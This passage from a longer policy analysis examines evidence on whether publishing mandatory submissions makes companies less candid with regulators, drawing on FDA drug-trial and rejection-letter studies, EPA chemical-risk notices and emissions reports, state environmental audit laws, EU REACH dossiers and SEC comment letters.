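The Danish evidence was mostly about individuals. Drug trials provide better evidence about companies, because a drug company usually describes the same trial to both regulators and the public. To win approval in the United States, it must give the FDA the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, including those in which the drug failed. For a long time, it could choose what to tell the public through journals and press releases. Researchers can compare the two accounts to see what companies leave out when they have a choice.

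### Two versions of the antidepressant trials

In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with any journal articles on the same trials. The trials tested 12 drugs that the FDA had approved between 1987 and 2002. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) made the same comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Both times the researchers treated the FDA's reviews as the complete record. They counted a trial as transparently reported if the article agreed with the FDA about whether the drug had clearly beaten a placebo on the trial's main outcome.

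The FDA judged about half of the 74 older antidepressant trials positive, and nearly all of these were published as positive. Only four of the 37 negative trials were reported transparently. The rest were either unpublished or published in a way that conflicted with the FDA's conclusion. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, a later reanalysis, reports that 23 of the 74 trials went unpublished. Journal editors probably share some of the blame, since they also prefer positive results.

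Leaving failed trials out of the journals made the drugs look better than they were. Turner and his colleagues measured each drug's benefit as an effect size, which is the average difference between patients on the drug and patients on the placebo, divided by a measure of how much patients vary. For the older drugs it was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. The trials of fluoxetine (Prozac) had all been published, but the drug still looked better in the journals than in the FDA's data, so the difference must have come from what the articles reported.

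The newer drugs did better overall, but the improvement was uneven.

| Drug | FDA approval | Trials | Negative trials | Negative trials transparently reported | Effect size: FDA data | Effect size: journals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desvenlafaxine | 2008 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Vilazodone | 2011 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Levomilnacipran | 2013 | 5 | 1 | 1 | virtually equal | virtually equal |
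| Vortioxetine | 2013 | 9 | 4 | 4 | virtually equal | virtually equal |

Of the 15 negative trials of the four newer drugs, 7 (47%) were transparently reported, compared with 11% for the older drugs. The exaggeration in effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

Six of the eight remaining failures never appeared in a journal. The other two, both trials of desvenlafaxine, appeared only in an article that pooled them. Neither trial had shown a significant benefit by itself, but the pooled result, which also relied on a different method of accounting for patients who had dropped out, was significant. The abstract gave the pooled result, and the two individual failures did not appear until the fifth page of the results, so a doctor who read only the abstract would have learned that the drug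 had a significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues pooled the same trials using the results the FDA had relied on, the effect size was 0.10 and could easily have been due to chance.

Journal editors and legislators made trials harder to hide in the years between the two groups of drugs. In 2004 an international committee of medical editors announced that its journals would publish only trials registered in advance, and in 2007 Congress required companies to register many trials publicly and report basic results. Turner and colleagues give a registry number for 22 of the 30 newer trials. All 22 were published in some form, but only two of the eight without a number were. This is consistent with the idea that companies find it harder to hide a trial once a public record shows it exists. However, the editors' rule also gave companies a reason to register the trials they already meant to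 publish.

Other factors may also have contributed to the improvement. The newer trials were typically three times as large, and large trials may be harder to leave unpublished. The four drugs came from only a few companies, and each company may have applied one publication policy to all its trials. Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major part, but they concede that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement without the rules.

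### Why the FDA received the fuller account

Supporters of the chilling claim can point out that companies told the FDA about failures they kept from the public, which is consistent with firms being franker in private. Supporters of the discipline claim can answer that doctors did not know how misleading the journals were until outsiders read the FDA's reviews. Both points are correct, but neither establishes that secrecy made the companies candid, because the FDA could do much more than offer secrecy to get them to disclose failures.

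The FDA receives the plan for a trial before the trial begins, so it knows that the trial exists and what the company intended to measure. It also demands the underlying data. This makes it very hard for the company to conceal a failure or switch to a more flattering outcome, which puts q, the chance of detection in the reporting rule, close to one. R, the regulatory cost, may also have been lower than expected, since the FDA approved vilazodone even though five of its seven trials had failed. With q high and R low, a company would have good reason to report its failures even if P, the cost of publicity, were high.

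Companies also faced some chance that their submissions would become public. The FDA publishes its reviews of many drugs after approving them, which is how Turner and colleagues obtained the reviews. By the time of the newer drugs, a company could expect its failed trials to become visible if its application succeeded, and the makers of vilazodone and desvenlafaxine submitted theirs anyway. This is good evidence that the prospect of publication does not stop companies from handing over whole trials when the regulator already knows about them. It is much weaker evidence about subtler forms of holding back, because FDA staff wrote the reviews, which therefore do not show how frankly the companies described the failures.

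Drug companies sometimes left gaps in mandatory submissions to the FDA, even though they had every reason to expect the documents to stay private while the application was pending. The FDA can refuse to start reviewing an application if too much is missing. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined all 103 such refusals for selected types of application submitted from 2008 to 2017. The FDA gave 644 reasons for these refusals, 84.5% of which concerned scientific or technical deficiencies. In 27 letters it noted that the company had not followed its earlier advice or dealt with problems it had raised, most often about trial design. Only 4% of applications were refused, and the gaps may reflect haste or a disagreement about what was needed.

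### Refusal letters and press releases

When the FDA decides not to approve a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. For years it kept these letters confidential, and the company could describe them to investors and patients more or less as it liked. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, Lurie, Chahal and colleagues (2015) used the FDA's own files to check those descriptions. They divided each of 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 into separate statements and looked for matching statements in the company's press release.

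The companies' press releases covered 93 of the 687 statements in the FDA's letters, or 14%. Companies issued no press release for 11 letters, and for another 13 they issued one that matched nothing in the letter. The FDA called for a new trial of safety or efficacy in 32 letters, and companies mentioned this in 19 press releases. In seven letters, the FDA reported that more patients had died among those who received the drug, which companies mentioned in only one press release.

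Two lawyers, Karst and Torrente (2015), objected in a reply, *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, that these figures lacked context. They said Lurie and colleagues had not established how many of the FDA's reasons were material, or how many of the companies were subject to American securities rules. They also noted that several of the researchers worked for the FDA, which had wanted to publish the letters for years, and suggested that Lurie's paper might be advocacy.

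Materiality is a fair objection to the 14% figure, since a letter may list a dozen small manufacturing problems and nobody expects a press release to repeat them all. But it does not explain why six of the seven companies left a higher death rate among treated patients out of their press releases, because that is about as material as a finding can be.

Chahal and colleagues, who also worked at the FDA, found even less disclosure of the earlier refusals to start a review. Companies announced 16 of the 103 letters and mentioned 35 of the 644 reasons in them. None published a whole letter. Companies whose shares traded in the United States announced 14 of their 42 letters. Private American companies announced one of 35, and the company that announced it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Pressure from investors, or the law protecting them, seems to have made companies more willing to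 admit a refusal, but it did much less to make them explain it. The traded companies disclosed only 20 of the 194 reasons in their letters.

These studies measure how candid companies were with the public. They cannot show how candid the same companies were with the FDA, because the confidential documents they used were the FDA's letters, not the companies' applications. They do show why a regulator might want to publish its own account of a decision, because otherwise the company's account is often the only one anyone can read.

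### What compulsory reporting changed

American law now makes companies post the results of many trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. The registry also lists trials that have not reported, so anyone can see which results are missing. Enforcement has been weak. Turner and colleagues wrote that the government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected, which they blamed on a lack of political will.

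The registry's format seems to have mattered a great deal. *Reporting of the safety from allergic rhinitis trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* compares registry entries with journal articles for 45 trials on hay fever and similar allergies. Thirty-five ended before a new federal rule on reporting results, which added a table for deaths from any cause, and ten ended after it.

| | Trials | Registry entry reports on deaths | Journal article reports on deaths |
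|---|---|---|---|
| Ended before the rule | 35 | 4 | 17 |
| Ended after the rule | 10 | 10 | 4 |

Before the rule, the journals were a better source on deaths than the registry. Afterwards, every registry entry gave the number of deaths, but the journals had not improved. Ten trials is a small sample, and deaths are rare in trials of hay fever treatments, so most companies lost nothing by filling in the registry's new table. Both the registry and the journals were public throughout, so publicity cannot explain why only the registry improved. The most likely explanation is that the new table required companies to answer a specific question.

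Researchers found similar differences in drug trials for COVID-19, where deaths were much more common. In *Evaluation of consistency in adverse event reporting between trial registry and publications*, the registry and the journal article disagreed about serious harms for 72% of publications and about deaths for 59%. Some of the disagreements were probably harmless. The registry entries for 21 trials reported that nobody had died, but only 12 of the matching articles did, and some authors may not have thought to mention that there were no deaths. But when an article doesn't mention deaths, readers can't tell from the article alone whether there were none or it left them out.

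Companies also include more information about harms in their reports to regulators than in their articles. A systematic review, *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies*, cites one comparison in which the published versions did not fully describe 67% of the types of harm found in unpublished data. One exception is a comparison in which published sources reported more deaths and suicides than unpublished ones, though the two sets of sources did not cover the same trials.

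Registration may also have changed which results researchers claimed. A trial can measure twenty outcomes, and a researcher who doesn't have to name the main one in advance can wait for the results and choose the best. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by an American public health institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onward. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and all of the later ones had.

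Kaplan and Irvin also looked at the later trials' results on other measures. Twelve of the 25 trials found a significant benefit for the heart on some measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been able to make one of those the main measure after seeing the data, the later trials might have looked almost as successful as the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that the drop has other possible causes. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an additional benefit, and the institute had become more closely involved in designing trials. Of the 25 later trials, 18 received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Many of their researchers must have chosen a main outcome before they could register it, so registration is unlikely to be the only reason they stuck to it. The trials were also publicly funded, though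 companies contributed money or drugs to most of the later ones. The study does not test what companies tell a regulator.

### Rosiglitazone

Outsiders have sometimes used disclosed trials to find a risk that no single trial revealed. In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit for suppressing results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children (Sim and Detmer, 2005, *Beyond Trial Registration*). The company also agreed to post summaries of its trials on a public website. The summaries covered trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, many of which had never appeared in a journal.

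Steven Nissen, a cardiologist, and Kathy Wolski, a statistician, later used the website to collect these trials. Few patients in any one trial had a heart attack, so each trial looked unremarkable. When Nissen and Wolski combined the trials, they found significantly more heart attacks among patients who took rosiglitazone than among those who did not. Their article caused an immediate public controversy, and the FDA eventually restricted the drug. It later lifted the restrictions after experts re-examined a large trial and did not confirm the danger.

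The company had already pooled its trials and given the FDA an analysis that pointed in the same direction, although the case is often told as a victory for disclosure over a secretive company. The FDA was still considering that analysis and had not warned the public. Publication therefore did not make this submission more candid, but it let outsiders put pressure on a regulator that already had the findings, as earlier disclosure might have done at SVB.

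Nissen and Wolski needed the number of patients and the number of heart attacks in each group, which trial summaries supply in much the same form every time. They could not have calculated their result from cautious prose. The later doubts about that result show that outsiders with only summary figures can raise an alarm that better data do not support. A company that expects such alarms has a reason to oppose publication even if it has hidden nothing.

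### Whether companies write differently for publication

Companies report a trial to regulators mainly through a clinical study report. These reports follow an international guideline from 1995, when companies could expect few people outside a regulator to read them. As regulators, particularly in Europe, began to open the reports to the public, professional medical writers produced new advice on drafting them. A group from the European and American writers' associations spent two years on a manual called CORE Reference and published it in May 2016, according to *Critical review of the TransCelerate Template for clinical study reports (CSRs)*.

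The manual is direct evidence that publication changes how people write mandatory submissions. *Developing the Clarity and Openness in Reporting* offers practical suggestions for writing reports that will need as little redaction as possible before release. Patients' privacy was one of the main concerns. If a report describes a 54-year-old woman at a particular hospital who collapsed on a particular day, a neighbor might recognize her. If the writer keeps these details in a separate part of the report, the company can redact that part and publish the rest intact.

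This kind of drafting need not deprive the regulator of any information, because the details are still in the file. It could even help outside readers, who would get a report with fewer redactions. It could do harm if writers began to leave details out altogether, or used it for facts that embarrass the company rather than the patient. The manual is not evidence that either has happened. To find out, researchers would have to compare reports on similar trials written before and after European publication began. The reports' fixed structure would help, since researchers could compare the section on deaths in an old report with the same section in a new one. But old reports released through lawsuits are likely to concern drugs that were already in trouble.

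In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of its letters refusing to approve drugs, and that September it announced that it would release new ones as it issued them. Company announcements seem to have become more detailed since. Disc Medicine, for example, published its own letter when it announced a refusal in February 2026. Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, said in BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* that companies appeared to be giving more detail, but that this was a personal feeling and she had not yet seen a quantitative analysis. Analysts who advise investors have an interest in the policy because it gives them free information.

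Researchers could now do that analysis by repeating the work of Lurie and colleagues with newer press releases. The FDA's pauses in publishing rejection letters would help them. The agency paused publication in April 2026 after an unnamed company petitioned against the policy, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. On July 10 it released 14 letters, the oldest dated April 23. In November it appeared to stop again, according to Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*. If companies describe refusals more fully when they expect the letter to appear within days, their announcements should have become less complete during the pauses. The difference might be small, since a cautious company would have allowed for the letter being published later.

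Even a large difference would concern press releases, though, and so far there are only predictions about the effect on submissions. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that companies would write their submissions differently once they knew the FDA's letters would become public, and that the FDA would write its letters differently too. He expected both sides to adjust within about two years. He did not say whether the new submissions would be more careful or more guarded.

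Companies' objections suggest that they fear competitors at least as much as embarrassment. BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* reported a complaint in the petition that one published letter had given rivals "a roadmap" to approval. A company with that fear might want to describe its trial design in less detail, but it could leave out little from an application without risking a refusal.

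Companies have more freedom over what they disclose in meetings with the FDA while they are still developing a drug. They must submit their trial results, but they can decide how openly to discuss a doubt about a trial they have not yet run. Baral said that companies are "completely loath" to release the minutes of these meetings because they regard their questions and the FDA's answers as highly proprietary. If the FDA published the minutes, a company could ask blander questions or keep its doubts to itself, and its eventual application might look just as complete.

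## Chemical hazard notices, emissions reports and environmental audits

The FDA hears about drug trials in advance, but EPA, the environmental regulator, often gets no advance notice of tests on industrial chemicals. A company that finds tumours in its laboratory rats may be the only one that knows about the study.

One American law requires chemical companies to report evidence of serious risk, and another requires plants to report their yearly emissions for publication. Some states instead let companies keep their own environmental audits secret, hoping that they would carry out more of them.

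### Notices of substantial risk

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, in force since January 1977, applies to anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical. If they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment, they must tell EPA immediately, which EPA now interprets as within 30 days.

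Section 8(e) covers only information a company already has, and EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* (2017) explains that companies do not have to search for more. A company must submit a rat study that indicates a substantial risk, but the law does not require it to run such a study. The law therefore does nothing to stop companies from avoiding studies whose results they might have to report. Nearly all notices come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because toxicity tests are expensive.

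Companies also have a lot of freedom in how they write a notice. EPA asks them to identify the chemical, summarise the harm and give the supporting data, but there is no compulsory form. According to EPA (2022), notices range from short memos to full laboratory reports.

The statute does not require EPA to publish the notices, but the agency has done so for decades. A company can claim parts of a notice as confidential business information, but must then also supply a public copy that omits them. If it makes no claim, EPA puts the whole notice in ChemView, its public database.

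For a long time, companies avoided most of the publicity by claiming that the chemical's name was confidential. They did this routinely, according to The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021), so the public could read about a danger without learning which chemical caused it. In 2010 EPA announced that it would review these claims and publish the names if the claims were not legitimate. The industry objected that this violated its intellectual property rights.

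If many companies had been willing to report only because they could hide the name, the number of notices should have fallen. There is no sign that it did. EPA estimated 408 first notices a year for fiscal years 2013 to 2015, up from 299 in its previous estimate. This is weak evidence, because the number also depends on how many studies companies run, and companies could have put less in each notice without sending fewer.

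### What the amnesty brought in

In February 1991, after several enforcement cases, EPA opened the Compliance Audit Program, the amnesty that brought in thousands of old studies. Companies that joined agreed to pay a fixed penalty for each late study, up to an overall cap. In April, EPA revised the agreement so that companies neither admitted nor denied breaking the law.

The program ended in May 1996 with 123 companies taking part. EPA says they submitted about 10,500 notices, an average of 85 each. Coglianese and colleagues reported a slightly higher figure of 11,000 studies. EPA received 20,070 first notices between 1977 and November 2015, so more than half came from this program. The rest arrived at about 250 a year.

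The companies knew EPA made notices public, but they sent in the studies once the agency had limited the penalties. This suggests that punishment was a bigger obstacle than publicity. This doesn't show that publicity was unimportant, because companies could still claim the chemical's name as confidential, and under the revised agreement people suing them could not point to an admission.

The total probably also overstates how much serious evidence companies had held back. Once a company reached the penalty ceiling, it could submit more studies at no extra penalty, so it had good reason to include doubtful ones. The companies that blamed unclear rules also had some justification. EPA published a new reporting guide in June 1991, four months after the program opened. It later decided that its guidance on chemicals released into the environment needed rewriting, and did not finish the rewrite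 until 2003.

### DuPont's silence about PFOA

The best-known section 8(e) case concerned PFOA, a chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. PFOA belongs to the PFAS, a large family of fluorine compounds that break down very slowly. In the early 1980s DuPont learned that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby, and it found the chemical in local drinking water. It did not report these findings to EPA. About two decades later, the agency received them from a lawyer for nearby residents, who had obtained DuPont's internal documents through a lawsuit. DuPont denied breaking the law. In 2005 it settled without admitting liability and paid what was then EPA's largest administrative penalty.

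Weak detection explains more of DuPont's silence than fear of publicity does. EPA had no way to know about a blood test carried out inside the company, and the findings might never have come out without the lawsuit. Fear of publicity could have contributed, since news of PFOA in the water would have alarmed DuPont's neighbours and invited lawsuits. But DuPont could have reported the blood results and claimed the chemical's name as confidential, as other companies routinely did.

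DuPont's later behaviour supports this. Between 2006 and 2013 it sent EPA 16 notices about GenX, the PFAS compound it had introduced to replace PFOA. The notices described cancer and reproductive problems in laboratory animals, and EPA made them public. DuPont had as much reason as before to fear publicity, but it had just paid a large penalty, and EPA knew about GenX and expected test results.

The comparison is imperfect because a finding in rats is less embarrassing than one in a worker's baby, so DuPont may have found the GenX studies easier to disclose. Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's fluorine chemicals, did report in March 2021 that about 80% of blood samples from workers at one foreign plant contained a GenX compound. But EPA was not posting new notices online at the time, so this report is weak evidence of how the company would have behaved if it had expected immediate publicity.

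EPA made little use of the GenX notices for years. The Intercept found them in the public database in 2016, when the agency appeared to be unaware of them. EPA relied heavily on them in the toxicity assessments it published in October 2021, but by then GenX had entered the drinking water of more than a million people in North Carolina. DuPont's notices were specific enough to support those assessments. EPA caused the delay, and an outside reader had to point it out.

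### Three years without online posting

In January 2019 EPA almost entirely stopped adding notices to ChemView. It had posted 481 in 2017 and 569 in 2018, but only two over the next three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Stops Posting ‘Critically Important’ Chemical Risk Data* (2021). EPA said the only employee who did this work had retired. A lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice suspected that the industry had lobbied for the change.

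EPA began posting again in January 2022, less than a month after an advocacy group sued for the information (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Resumes Posting Chemical Risk Data to Agency Website*, 2022). By November it had published more than 3,300 notices from the years it had not been posting them, and EPA (2022) promised to try to post new ones within a week.

If publicity discourages reporting, companies should have sent more notices while posting had stopped and fewer after it resumed. EPA must renew its paperwork estimates every few years, and these give some idea of whether this happened. The middle row comes from EPA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2022) and the last row from the newest edition of EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*.

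| Period | Notices a year | Companies reporting | Online posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years 2013–2015 | 408 | 59 | Yes |
| Estimate published in February 2022 | 343 | 51 | Probably stopped for part of the period |
| 2022–2024 | 552 | 35 | Resumed |

The numbers moved in the opposite direction from what the chilling claim predicts. The middle row's figure of 343 is doubtful, because EPA's announcement did not give the years it covers, and it looks low against two other counts. The Intercept counted at least 1,240 notices between January 2019 and November 2021, or about 440 a year, and EPA's running totals imply an average of about 510 a year between late 2015 and late 2025. But even if the true figure for the lapse was 440, companies sent more notices after posting resumed.

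This is still a poor test of the effect of publicity. Anyone could still ask EPA's docket center for a copy of the notices, and companies had no promise that the files would stay off the internet, where they eventually appeared. The later total also came from far fewer companies, which sent about 16 notices each, so a few large testing programs could account for the whole increase.

Comparing the contents of the notices would be a better test than comparing the totals. Researchers could compare notices from 2019–2021 with those sent just after posting resumed, and check how often companies attached the full study or claimed the chemical's name as confidential. The comparison would need to end before the new rules in EPA's *Confidential Business Information Claims under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* took effect, because they changed how companies make such claims. If companies were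 more candid when they expected fewer readers, the 2019–2021 notices should be more detailed.

The lapse may also have made the notices harder for EPA's own staff to use. Two of its scientists told The Intercept that the internal database was so difficult to search that risk assessors rarely saw the new notices. EPA denied this and said its assessors routinely used the notices.

Employees are one possible source of information for EPA about missing notices. A company can take over its employees' personal duty to report if it has a procedure for passing findings up to management. Under that procedure, the company must tell employees whether it sent their information to EPA and, if it didn't, that they can send it themselves. An employee who wrote the rat study is much better placed than an outside reader to notice that the company never reported it.

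### Emissions that the public can see

The Toxics Release Inventory makes much more company information public than section 8(e) does. Since the late 1980s, industrial plants above a certain size have had to report their annual releases of each listed chemical, and EPA publishes the amounts by plant. Residents can look up the nearest factory, and journalists can rank the worst polluters. Plants have since reported large reductions in their releases.

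A plant can reduce its reported emissions by polluting less or by changing its estimate. Most of the numbers are estimates, because the law does not require plants to install monitors for this purpose. An engineer might multiply the amount of solvent a plant uses by a standard factor, and choosing a lower factor would reduce the reported total without changing actual emissions.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. The monitors did not always show the large reductions that plants reported.

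This comparison cannot show that any particular plant misreported, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from plants too small to report, and wind can carry a factory's emissions away from the nearest monitor. But if plants had cut their emissions as much as they claimed, concentrations should generally have fallen too, unless other sources had grown.

Their other method used the first digits of the numbers. In many large collections of measurements that range from very small to very large, the share of numbers beginning with the digit *d* is close to log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*). Under this pattern, known as Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who make up numbers tend to spread the first digits too evenly.

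Genuine measurements do not always have more low first digits than high ones, so de Marchi and Hamilton compared the plants' reports with monitored concentrations of the same chemicals. If the monitored concentrations of a chemical followed this pattern, the plants' reports should have shown a similar one. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that plants were not reporting those emissions accurately.

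First digits that depart from Benford's law can result from fraud, but also from rounding or from many plants using the same rough estimate. Inaccurate reports can also fit the law. If every plant reported exactly half of its emissions, the first digits would still follow it, because multiplying all the numbers by the same amount preserves the pattern. Monitor readings could reveal that kind of underreporting only if it began or worsened during the period studied.

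The inventory therefore shows that published reports can show large improvements without becoming accurate. There was no earlier, unpublished inventory to compare them with, so the inventory cannot establish that publication made them less accurate. Plants would also have had a reason to understate their lead emissions in reports that only EPA saw, since regulators might act on a high figure.

The lead reports seem to have become more accurate later. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, used a change in regulation as an experiment and tested the data with Benford's law. They called the improvement a puzzle. Publicity alone cannot explain it, because the reports were public before and after the change.

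### Secret audits

Publicity could do more damage before a company has anything to report, by discouraging it from looking for problems. An environmental audit is a company's own check on whether it is obeying environmental law, and most audits are voluntary. In the early 1990s companies complained that audit results could be used against them. They often cited the brewer Coors, which investigated its own emissions, told Colorado's regulators about violations they might never have found, and was then penalized.

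Many states responded with audit laws. Some of these laws created a privilege, which keeps audit documents out of court and away from people suing the company. Others offered immunity, which reduces or removes the penalty if a company reports and corrects a violation it discovered itself, but does not keep the documents secret.

Denmark's aviation reform had combined secrecy with immunity, but not all American states did the same for environmental audits. According to an EPA list, *State Audit Privilege and Immunity Laws & Self-Disclosure Laws and Policies*, Arkansas, Illinois, Indiana and Oregon adopted only privilege, while Minnesota, New Jersey and Rhode Island adopted only immunity. Others, including Alaska, adopted both.

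Guerrero and Innes used these differences to study industries in each state from 1989 to 2003. They found that privilege and limited immunity each tended to reduce toxic pollution and government enforcement activity. Broader immunity increased pollution and inspections, which they attributed to companies having less reason to prevent violations.

The result for privilege is the best evidence from these American regimes that secrecy can do some good, because it separates the effect of secrecy from that of a promise not to punish. Guerrero and Innes attribute the result to companies auditing themselves more, finding problems earlier and fixing them. But pollution is only an indirect measure of auditing. The usual source of toxic pollution data for those years is also the Toxics Release Inventory, so any study that relies on it has to assume that the audit laws did not change how plants estimated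 their emissions.

More direct evidence is less favourable. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which does research for state lawmakers, studied the audit laws in the 1990s and found no basis for the claim that the laws led to more or better audits. The study might have missed an effect that was small or slow to appear.

EPA opposed state privilege and immunity laws. In 1995 it introduced its own policy, which reduced penalties for companies that found, disclosed and corrected their violations, but did not make their audits secret. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the policy if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity. The economist Sarah Stafford found in *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007) that hazardous-waste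 facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they were inspected often, and that those that disclosed were inspected less afterwards.

In terms of the reporting model, these facilities responded to a higher chance of detection and milder consequences for reporting, without any promise of secrecy. Neither study shows what further effect privilege would have had.

Leniency also didn't necessarily get EPA the information it most needed. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) compared the violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those that EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor and more often involved missing paperwork than pollution. Companies may have fixed their serious problems without telling anyone, or they may not have looked for them.

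Privilege also never gave companies complete protection, because a state privilege law does not necessarily apply in federal court. The law firm Adams and Reese describes a 2021 case in which a company in Texas, accused of violating the federal Clean Air Act, claimed that its emissions test reports and parts of its permit documents were privileged. The court accepted that Texas law created a privilege but refused to recognise one in federal court, largely because EPA opposed it.

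The company's claim shows how privilege for voluntary audits could spread to mandatory submissions, because regulators use test reports and permit documents to check compliance. The ruling also makes the research on privilege harder to interpret. A company that knows a federal court may order it to disclose its audit has less reason to change its behaviour, so a finding that privilege had no effect would not show that reliable secrecy has none. *Privilege by Design* (Hester, 2022) describes a stalemate between the states and EPA and proposes using experiments to help define a privilege that courts could recognise.

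### Europe's published dossiers

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, leaves companies less room to avoid testing than section 8(e) does. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must generally register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and submit a dossier of prescribed safety information, with more required for larger amounts. ECHA publishes much of each dossier online, including study summaries, although companies can ask it to keep some details confidential. Anyone who knows the rules can therefore see when a required test is missing.

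Even so, most of the dossiers that ECHA has examined in detail have lacked information that the law requires. The agency tends to pick dossiers it has reason to doubt, so this does not show that most dossiers are deficient. Many of the gaps are also visible in the dossiers themselves. Under REACH, animal tests are a last resort, and a company may argue that it can predict a chemical's effects from data on a similar one. If ECHA rejects the argument, the dossier fails, but the company has not hidden anything.

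Outside readers can check whether a dossier includes a fertility study more easily than whether the study was done well, because they usually see only a summary. They would also have to check thousands of chemicals. And companies could usually keep selling a chemical while ECHA pursued missing data, so they had little to lose if a reader noticed a gap.

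## SEC comment letters before and after publication

A company listed on the US stock market has more to lose from a gap in its reports than a company registering a chemical in Europe, because investors who distrust its accounts can sell its shares the same day. Listed companies must file an annual report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If SEC staff find something unclear or incomplete in a report, they send the company a comment letter and expect a written reply.

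Until 2004 the public seldom saw SEC comment letters or companies' replies. The SEC now publishes both, and researchers have used freedom of information (FOIA) requests to learn about earlier reviews, so they can make the before-and-after comparison that was impossible in the nuclear case. But the documents deal with finances rather than safety, and the researchers mostly measured the quality of companies' accounts, not the candor of their replies.

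### What became public

If SEC staff think a software company has counted the revenue from a three-year contract too early, they can write to ask why. The company might defend its method, supply more information or promise to change its next report, and the exchange can run to several rounds. Most accounting problems that come to the SEC's attention are resolved this way, according to *Regulatory Transparency and the Alignment of Private and Public Enforcement* by Hutton, Shu and Zheng. Since 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the SEC to review every listed company at least once every three years.

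On June 24, 2004, the SEC (2004) announced that it would publish its comment letters and companies' replies for filings made after August 1. It was already releasing more and more of them in response to FOIA requests, and it wanted everyone to have free access. It would wait at least 45 days after each review ended. The first letters appeared in May 2005, and the SEC shortened the delay to 20 days in 2012.

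Firms' annual reports were public before and after the change. The SEC began publishing its previously private discussions with firms about those reports, so any loss of candor should show up first in the firms' replies.

### What people expected in 2004

When the SEC invited comments, several lawyers' groups predicted that companies would become more guarded. A committee of the American Bar Association (2004) expected that if the SEC routinely posted the extra information staff often request during a review, many more companies would ask to discuss the issues orally, which could slow reviews. The Association of the Bar of the City of New York (2004) predicted an "inevitable flood" of requests to keep parts of replies confidential, and more lawsuits. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2004) urged the staff to consider resolving sensitive comments in conversation before putting them in writing.

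Lawyers who advise companies have an obvious interest in saying this. SEC Insight (2004), an investment research firm, had no such interest. It had obtained thousands of pages of letters and replies through FOIA, and it welcomed publication. Yet its president, John Gavin, expected confidentiality claims to "dramatically increase" and some companies to try to keep matters "off the record" by talking instead of writing. He wanted the SEC to discourage such conversations and to settle every confidentiality claim before closing a review.

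Gavin had also seen that when companies could describe the letters in their own words, they typically used boilerplate and mentioned one or two minor-sounding issues, even when the SEC had raised serious ones. He gave no figures, but drug companies described the FDA's refusal letters in much the same way.

### Better accounts after public reviews

Duro, Heese and Ormazabal (2019), in *The effect of enforcement transparency*, tested whether publication made the reviews more effective. According to IESE Insight's *The supervision of listed companies*, they studied 11,215 reviews of annual reports from 1998 to 2013, 3,292 private and 7,923 public. They learned about the private reviews through FOIA requests.

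Duro and colleagues mainly measured the earnings response coefficient, which is how strongly a company's share price reacts when its quarterly profit differs from what investors expected. A stronger reaction suggests that investors find the profit figure more informative. They compared each company's coefficient in the 360 days before a review began with its coefficient in the 360 days after, then compared the change around public reviews with the change around private ones. The coefficients below come from their analysis of all the reviews together.

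| | 360 days before | 360 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 0.803 | 0.766 | −0.037 |
| Public reviews | 0.769 | 0.820 | +0.051 |

The rise around public reviews is about 7% on these figures, but Duro and colleagues put it at about 10% in a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They found no substantive evidence of a change around private reviews. The two changes differ by 0.088, but a good part of that difference comes from the small fall around private reviews, which may be due to chance.

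Duro and colleagues call the effect modest. For comparison, they cite a study in which the same coefficient fell by about 56% after companies had to make major corrections to their accounts. The improvement lasted two years on average.

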